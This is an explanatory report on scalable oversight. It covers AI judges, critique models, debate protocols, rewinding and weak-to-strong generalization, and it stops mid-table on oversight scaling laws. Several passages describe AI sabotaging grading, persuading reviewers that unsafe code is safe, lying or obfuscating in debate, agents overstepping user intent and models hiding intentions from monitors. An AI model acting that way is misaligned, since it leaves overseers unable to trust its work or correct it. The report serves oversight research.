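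Developers also still need human labels to check the AI judge, but far fewer than they need for training. If a judge agrees with people about 75% of the time, a sample of 50 comparisons measures that rate to within about 12 percentage points. Measuring it to within 3 points takes about 800 comparisons, which would cost roughly $1,000 at $1.30 each. The required sample size is the same whether the judge has labelled ten thousand pairs or ten million, but a developer needs a fresh sample as the model's answers change.

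## Why let models help supervise models, and how does an assisted reviewer work?

A developer can keep human graders as the judges and give them a model as an assistant, instead of replacing them with one. This is the main idea in scalable oversight, the study of how a supervisor can reliably judge a system more capable than itself.

The cost argument and the accuracy argument rest on different definitions of the problem. In 2016, Dario Amodei and others defined it, in Bodkin and colleagues' summary, as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, which is mainly a problem of cost. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires, which is a problem of accuracy. A bilingual reader can reliably check one translated menu but not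 a million, while a reviewer with a month to examine an encryption program might still miss a subtle flaw.

### The argument and its critics

The case for scalable oversight has three premises:

1. Good supervision requires human judgment, at least where no automatic check can settle what counts as success.
2. Unaided people can't supply enough good judgments, because there are too few of them and because they miss too many errors.
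3. A model can make a piece of work easier for a person to check.

Developers should therefore use models to help people supervise other models. The claim that models make checking easier is more modest than the claim that checking is easier than doing the task. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, point out that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A reviewer might never notice that a 300-line program gives February the wrong number of days, but could confirm it within minutes once someone pointed to the line.

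An assistant has to save people time on work they judge accurately but slowly, and point out the errors they miss on other work, even if that makes the review take longer.

Anyone who expects AI judges to become better than people at every kind of grading will see no need for human judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) replies that people may keep some strengths that models lack, that only people can settle what they want in a new situation, and that a capable model might sabotage the grading.

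*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a problem for the claim that models make checking easier. People struggle to judge the tasks they need help with, so they can't easily verify that a method of helping them works. A review would feel easier even if the assistant had wrongly persuaded the reviewer that a program was safe.

Bodkin and colleagues accept that there are too few people to review AI output, and they expect its volume to overwhelm reviewers long before models produce work that experts can't understand. But they consider it meaningless to approve work without understanding it. On that view, an assistant that supplies only a verdict lets people skip checking rather than making it easier.

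### How a critique model works

A critique model reads a question and an answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. A person reads the comments, decides which are correct and rates the answer.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI built an early version for summaries of short texts. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft, and a summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention the video game. The researchers paid people to write critiques and fine-tuned the model to imitate those critiques. They also trained it to predict whether a person would find a critique helpful.

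In the experiment, reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some reviewers also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model, with the ones it predicted to be most helpful at the top. These reviewers could adopt a critique with one click and edit it.

Assisted reviewers found about 50% more flaws. Some of these might have been mistaken criticisms that reviewers accepted too readily, so another test used summaries that people had written with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. Assistance therefore improved accuracy but didn't save time. The model could also recognise some flawed answers but not explain what was wrong with them, and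 this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programs that ChatGPT had written. They trained their critique model, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which needs people to rank critiques. Ranking is difficult when nobody knows which bugs a program contains, so contractors first inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They also checked that an existing critique model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Critique models trained without inserted bugs performed much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better.

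CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time on inserted ones.

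OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique. These second raters substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the 24% group as suspicious, but the result shows that ordinary labels contained errors a critique could expose.

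The most direct test of judgment gave contractors 20 minutes to decide, without running any code, which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem passed all the tests. Here, critiques made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because they had generated many solutions to find each correct one, but only one critique per solution. They didn't test whether critiques lead to a better trained model, since that would have required expensive separate training runs.

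### Real bugs and false alarms

A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that don't exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program is supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checks this by testing whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly flagged that a file in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the test, but it exaggerated the seriousness of several harmless features in the program.

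McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + w × number of comments

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and has two comments, and another scores 1.4 and has five. With w at 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With w at 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6.

A person can also remove a model's false alarms. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though more than the critiques contractors wrote alone.

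OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole code repository and run the code. Many earlier tools saw only the changed lines. If a programmer changes a function to return seconds instead of minutes, the new lines may look fine while a file elsewhere still expects minutes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that repository access and the ability to run code let the reviewer catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. They want it to make the comments that maximise

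P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves $200, reading and checking a comment costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 14% chance of being right. A comment that catches a typo and saves only $5 loses money even if it is certain to be right.

When a model grades another model during training, Trębacz and colleagues want it to catch as many mistakes as possible and will tolerate false alarms. They accept that a reviewer meant for people will miss somewhat more bugs, because people stop using one that raises too many false alarms.

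The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. When the reviewer commented on code written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, authors made a change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for human-written code. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on the agent's code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but these differences give some reason for doubt.

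### What it costs to find a bug

Anthropic's Code Review costs about $15–25 for a typical pull request (a proposed change to shared code), according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches a new code review tool to check AI-generated content*. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines. If the large changes cost $25 and the small ones $15, finding each issue costs about $3 in a large change and $30 in a small one, though an issue is not necessarily a serious bug. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but they may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

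The cost of finding a serious bug is

(cost of the person's time + cost of the automated review) / number of serious bugs found

Suppose 20 of 100 code changes each contain one serious bug. A reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes 50 minutes per change, as OpenAI's contractors did. An automated review costs $20, and each false alarm takes the reviewer 5 minutes. The table's detection rates of 27% without assistance and 45% with it are illustrative, since they come from Saunders and colleagues' work on summaries. The last row shows a hypothetical reviewer who spends only 10 minutes on the model's comments and finds 40% of the bugs.

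| Method | Cost per change | Serious bugs found | Cost per serious bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $50 | 5.4 | $930 |
| Person with model, two false alarms per change | $80 | 9 | $890 |
| Person with model, three false alarms per change | $85 | 9 | $940 |
| Person reads only the model's comments | $30 | 8 | $375 |

One extra false alarm per change makes an assisted review cost more per bug found than an unaided one. The cheapest method still misses 12 of the 20 bugs. A full assisted review with two false alarms finds one more bug than the cheapest method and costs another $5,000. That is too much to pay for finding a bug in a website's colour scheme, but well worth it for one that could expose customers' bank details. A developer would stop at the model's comments if it cared mainly about cost, but might pay for the full review if accuracy mattered more.

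### Splitting a hard question

Critiques still leave one person to judge a whole piece of work. Other methods divide the work into parts that are easier to judge.

The simplest method is step-by-step grading, also called process supervision. Suppose a ten-step solution to a mathematics problem has a sign error in step four. Grading only the final answer discourages all ten steps, including the three correct ones before the error, while grading each step penalises the error. Step-by-step grading can also expose a solution that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which step-by-step supervision outperformed grading only the outcome in mathematical reasoning. The drawback is that the grader has to make ten judgments instead of one.

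Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and others proposed in 2018, is meant for questions that nobody could answer alone. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the current model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the new model answers the parts, so the person can attempt a harder question.

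Recursive reward modelling applies a similar idea to evaluation. A developer uses RLHF to train a model on a task that people can judge, such as finding errors in a paragraph. That model then helps people judge a harder task, such as writing a chapter. A model trained on those judgments helps people judge an even harder task. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this process and don't know whether further steps would work.

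A medical question that Chatrath and colleagues use as an example shows how errors can build up. Did a patient in intensive care develop a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan? An assistant might split this into five sub-questions:

| Sub-question | Correct answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| What was the patient's normal creatinine level? | 0.9 mg/dL |
| When did the scan take place? | Monday, 10 a.m. |
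| What was the highest level in the next 48 hours? | 1.3 mg/dL |
| Did the patient already have end-stage kidney disease? | No |
| Does a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL count as an injury? | Yes |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The level rose by 0.4, so the answer is yes. But suppose the assistant used 1.1, a reading taken during an earlier illness, as the normal level. The rise would be only 0.2, and the final answer would be no, even though the other four sub-answers were right.

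If a question has n parts, all of them matter, and each answer is independently right with probability a, then the chance that they are all right is

aⁿ

If five answers each have a 95% chance of being correct, all five will be correct 77% of the time. If each question splits into five more, all 25 answers will be correct only 28% of the time. A reviewer who corrected 80% of the wrong answers would raise each answer's reliability to 99%, and the chance that all 25 were correct to 78%. In practice, some errors don't affect the conclusion, and others affect several answers at once.

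The split can also be wrong. If the assistant left out a question about existing kidney disease, every answer could be right and the conclusion still wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) saw a failure like this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. One task was to decide whether an AI was behaving deceptively in a conversation. When the conversation was about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about deception. Splitting gave no improvement on any of the three deception datasets.

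Results on other tasks varied widely. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight datasets, so each could depend on a handful of answers.

### Do assisted people judge better?

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested assistance with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and researchers then check those answers with experts or against known answers. This partly answers the objection that nobody could tell whether oversight had worked, because researchers can test a method where the answers are known before relying on it where they aren't.

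Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about 5,000-word stories under a five-minute limit. They could ask the model anything. Some asked for definitions before showing it the question, or tested each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, while the model's best score alone was 66%. On the stories, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, and the model alone scored 67%. But the results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group because sandwiching requires non-experts and those participants had scored 84% and 89% without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors couldn't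 do. Even when a group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a more realistic task, checking 1,918 factual sentences from the Gemini model's answers. Their fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time. People were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The researchers then kept the model's verdict when it was confident and used the people's majority vote on the 280 sentences where it wasn't. The gain from handing over cases like this is

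share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy on them − the model's accuracy on them)

People judged 71.3% of the 280 sentences correctly, compared with 60.5% for the model, so their judgments raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. Perfect human judgment on those sentences would have raised it only to about 93.5%, because nobody would have checked the model's confident mistakes.

Jain and colleagues also showed people different parts of the model's work. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the model was right, but worse when it was wrong. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided people when the model was right, and no worse when it was wrong. When people judged the 280 sentences with this evidence, total accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since people from the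 earlier rounds could take part again.

In a later round, unaided people were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some of their earlier errors therefore came from inexperience rather than a limit on human ability, which slightly weakens the premise that unaided people miss too much.

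Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit on a broader mix of tasks. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone, and combining its answers with people's raised this to 69.3%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. The participants weren't experts, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably.

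People can also make a good model's judgments worse. In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a model was right 90% of the time, but people who saw its predictions and made the final decision were right only 76% of the time because they overruled it too often. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that a rater who sees a persuasive explanation might instead always defer to the assistant.

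| Trial | Task | Model alone | People and model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Exam questions | 66% | 75% | +10 points |
| Bowman and colleagues | Stories, five minutes | 67% | 77% | +10 points |
| Jain and colleagues | Fact-checking | 87.7% | 91.3% | +3.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Mixed questions | 68.9% | 69.3% | +0.4 points |
| *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* | Lie detection | 90% | 76% | −14 points |

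Model strength doesn't fully explain these differences, since Bowman and colleagues' model scored about as well on its tasks as Xu and colleagues' model did on its own. The kind of help probably matters too. Bowman and colleagues' participants could question the model and look up its quotations, while the 0.4-point gain came from combining answers that people and the model had given separately.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also tested an assistant that cites evidence for reviewers to check, in cases that a court may decide without hearing from the defendant. Across 204 paired comparisons, accuracy rose by 6.0% and reviewing time fell by over 25%. This is better evidence for the cost argument than Saunders and colleagues' experiment, in which assisted reviewers found more flaws but didn't work faster.

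### What developers use in production

If assisted code review counts as scalable oversight, there is a documented case of a leading AI developer using it in production, although Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was none. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that its model reviewed every internal pull request, and that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. By October of that year, the model was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by Trębacz with the same title as the written account, presents the system as "scalable oversight in practice".

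Anthropic uses a similar system to help people review nearly every pull request. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of these receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that a person still decides whether to approve each change. More comments don't prove that engineers catch more serious bugs.

The October claim is better supported for more elaborate methods. Neither company describes using iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling or debate (in which two models argue before a judge) to supervise its production models. Their accounts of code review don't describe people using critiques to produce training labels, either. When OpenAI trains models to write code, automated checks grade the work directly.

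Some production systems go further and take the person out of most decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent may act outside its restricted workspace. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need approval. The reviewing agent approves 713 and blocks 7, and the coding agent stops to ask a person about only 3. In tests, the reviewing agent blocked 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. OpenAI warns that the system is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

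Letting models do more of the checking could also worsen the loss of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues want audits to catch. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises and approves that work, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the person doesn't have to understand it.

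## Can weaker judges supervise stronger models as the gap between them grows?

Weaker judges can supervise stronger models on some tasks, but the best results come from experiments in which the judge could have understood a document but wasn't given it. Researchers have studied two main approaches. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and may outperform its teacher.

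### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and both models learn from the result. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use just a model's first answer.

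"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out. The debate also stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to a holiday.

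The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's true, an opponent can easily expose a false statement, so honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues haven't proved this claim and treat it as something to test.

They did prove that in an idealised version, where the debaters are perfect and the judge is a program that can do only a modest amount of work, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers up to 1,048,576, when there are really 82,025. The judge can't check a million numbers. But Alice also has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits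 it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of digits correctly from random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters, who couldn't alter the pixels, chose which ones it saw.

### When nobody can find the flaw

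The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could do an enormous amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest debater needs far less, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could follow. For a large change to a program, they would have to document how and why every part works, which would lose the main advantage of a short debate.

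Shorter debates, which split a claim into parts and examine only one, have a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She argues that it has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, which together cover every possibility. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone has. If the rules require Bob to name the false part of Alice's argument, and only one range contains a factor, he has a 0.1% chance of guessing correctly. Alice doesn't need to know which range it is either. Debaters in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020 arrived at arguments like this without being told to.

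*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the prime number example, Bob could give each range a 99.9% chance of being free of factors. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and Bob wins if neither debater can locate a flaw.

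This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Her argument about the 1,000 ranges fails if even one of them contains a factor, so it would depend on tiny differences in Bob's probabilities even if the number were prime. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, whose conclusion holds despite small changes in the probabilities of its parts. For a computer program, she might provide many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test don't matter much.

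Under these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore fails to approve some true answers in order to avoid approving false ones. How many depends on how often difficult truths have stable arguments, which a proof can't determine. The original version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed it, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.

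### Questioning a model that can't remember

Debate also assumes that one of the debaters will argue for the right answer, which is a strong assumption when a developer is trying to find out whether it can trust its models at all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. The supervisor saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores that state and asks a different question, which can't be done with a person. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question.

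Suppose a model's conclusion depends on 10,000 small judgments, each of which a person could make. The model has to commit to an answer for every one, and the supervisor checks a random sample. The method works only if the conclusion is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the judgments wouldn't change it. A false conclusion then requires more than that fraction of wrong judgments, and the chance that t random checks miss all of them is at most

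(1 − ε)ᵗ

If ε is 10%, 18 checks would miss the problem at most 15% of the time, and 100 checks less than 0.003% of the time. If ε is 0.1%, reducing the chance of a miss to roughly 17% takes about 1,800 checks. A majority vote with a clear winner is robust in this sense, but a legal case that depends on a single email is not, because one wrong judgment could reverse the result. The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the supervisor doesn't restore.

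Guan and colleagues tested the method on majority votes of up to 67 million judgments from a digit-recognising program like the one in the 2018 experiment. The supervisor typically needed to check only about 76 judgments. For the largest vote, the method took an eighth as long as a direct calculation, but below about seven million judgments the direct calculation was faster. These results are good evidence that the method can reduce the work of supervision, but they don't show that human judgments are accurate, because the theory treats them as correct by definition.

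*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adds to the theory the mistakes people make while checking. In its example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts by comparing selected entries with fixed records. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Checking ten at random finds the conflict at most 20% of the time. Checking all 50 finds it unless the organiser misreads that entry. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of good entries, a perfect schedule passes ten checks 82% of the time and all 50 only 36% of the time. More checking catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones, so past a certain point the supervisor needs easier checks rather than additional ones.

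### What happened when people judged debates

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as both debaters and judges, including members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which software verified. Because the stories were fictional, judges could rarely guess the answer from what they already knew.

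The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After consultancies, 52% of mistakes happened because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. Better debaters should miss less, while better consultants should mislead judges in this way more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy.

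In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from model debaters on the same kind of story questions. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive.

| Study | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, with human debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
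| Khan and colleagues | People, with model debaters | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, with model debaters | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In these debates, persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. The effect of persuasiveness matters more for training than the accuracy figures do, because rewarding models for winning will make them more persuasive, whether or not the developer wants that.

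### Missing information and missing ability

The judges in these experiments hadn't read the story, but they could have understood it. A confirmed quotation gave them a fact they could trust and interpret themselves, much like a pixel in the digit experiment. But a judge might read every line of a physicist's proof and still be unable to tell which debater has interpreted it correctly.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations with nine sets of questions and model judges of different strengths. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater in the main experiments. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

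Debate beat consultancy across these tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also asked the judges to answer without help. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate beat unaided answers for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked better than debate.

When judges and debaters had the same text, the advantage mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no statistically significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, perhaps because that model was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, though we can learn little about weak judges from that comparison. In a separate test, stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than Khan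 and colleagues had found. Three rounds of debate worked no better than one.

So debate can get information out of an expert, but the experiments provide much weaker evidence that it can help a judge who lacks the necessary skill, which is the problem people will face if models become better than experts. The experiments were also limited because Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to win. Those models had already been through RLHF that encouraged honesty, so they may have been unusually bad at lying. According to Kenton and colleagues, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported promising results in 2023 from training debaters with reinforcement learning, but he also used the story questions.

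### Is it better to trust the model?

A supervisor could also ignore the debate and always accept the stronger model's answer. This strategy is surprisingly hard to beat if the model is usually right.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing this by looking at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions where everyone had the same information, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who heard only from that model was equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong. A judge who also heard from an opponent rejected more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

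Some invented acceptance rates show the trade-off:

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Hear only from the model | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Hear a debate | 88% | 55% | 81% |

Trusting the model gets the most answers right. A developer training the model might still prefer debate, because with debate it would reward far fewer wrong answers. Overall accuracy can therefore be a misleading way to compare methods of supervision.

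Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran a similar test with 192 people, using difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew the model was usually right but not always. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants who checked the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones.

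Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the trial in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either the model alone or the same people without help. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This could be partly because they asked more about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants did well simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's when they didn't.

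Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, they would score 55%. If they instead copied the other 60% of their answers from a model that is right 66% of the time on every kind of question, they would score about 80%. They would beat the model by about 14 points without spotting any of its mistakes. This advantage shrinks as models learn what people know, and disappears once the model knows all of it.

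### Judges respond to style

People may also choose the more impressive speaker instead of the more accurate one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using debates about detective stories with known solutions. One model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view, and left the other side's argument unchanged.

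Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. All four techniques seemed to help by similar amounts, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them.

The result probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. But a developer that rewards debaters for winning would also select for rhetoric that changes verdicts, and over far more attempts. The study also altered only one side at a time. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects on the verdicts might cancel out, but the developer would still be training its models to use jargon and bad logic. Debate needs a judge who finds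 the truth more persuasive than these techniques, and a judge who does now could stop doing so as debaters improve.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't try to improve the judge. It accepts that the labels will contain mistakes and relies on the strong model not to copy all of them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on the results. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to estimate how well it could have done. The share of the performance gap recovered is

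(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak model's labels and 85% after learning from correct ones. The strong model has recovered 15 of 25 points, or 60% of the gap. At 0%, it would do no better than the weak model, and at 100%, it would do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

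A student can outperform its teacher if it already has much of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, so that the labels mainly show it which task to do. The student is also more likely to do so if the teacher's mistakes are random. A teacher that misjudges translations at random can still convey what a good translation is, while one that always marks idioms as errors will teach the student to avoid idioms. More capable students may even learn these consistent mistakes more precisely.

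On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by encouraging the strong model to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. But when they trained reward models on people's preferences, the strong models recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This result is less encouraging for post-training, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that their strong models had been trained on a lot of human writing about these tasks. Pre-training text would contain much less about abilities that no person has.

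The share recovered can also stay the same while the shortfall grows. In the example above, the strong model ends up 10 points below what it could have achieved. If a later model could reach 98% with correct labels, recovering 60% of the gap would bring it to 83%, 15 points short. A developer also cannot calculate the share on the tasks where it most needs to, because it has no correct labels for them.

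### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens as the model becomes more capable than its supervisor. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, represents the supervisor and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Each model received one skill rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They used Elo ratings, the system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

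1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins only 1 game in 11.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, then rise with general ability, and then level off. They checked this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 in turn can't lose. Once models discovered this strategy, greater general ability couldn't improve their play.

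They then ran four games closer to real supervision. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest model is 400 points ahead of the first supervisor in general ability. In these estimates, the supervisor can work through a chain of intermediate models where that helps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated success |
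|---|---|---|---|
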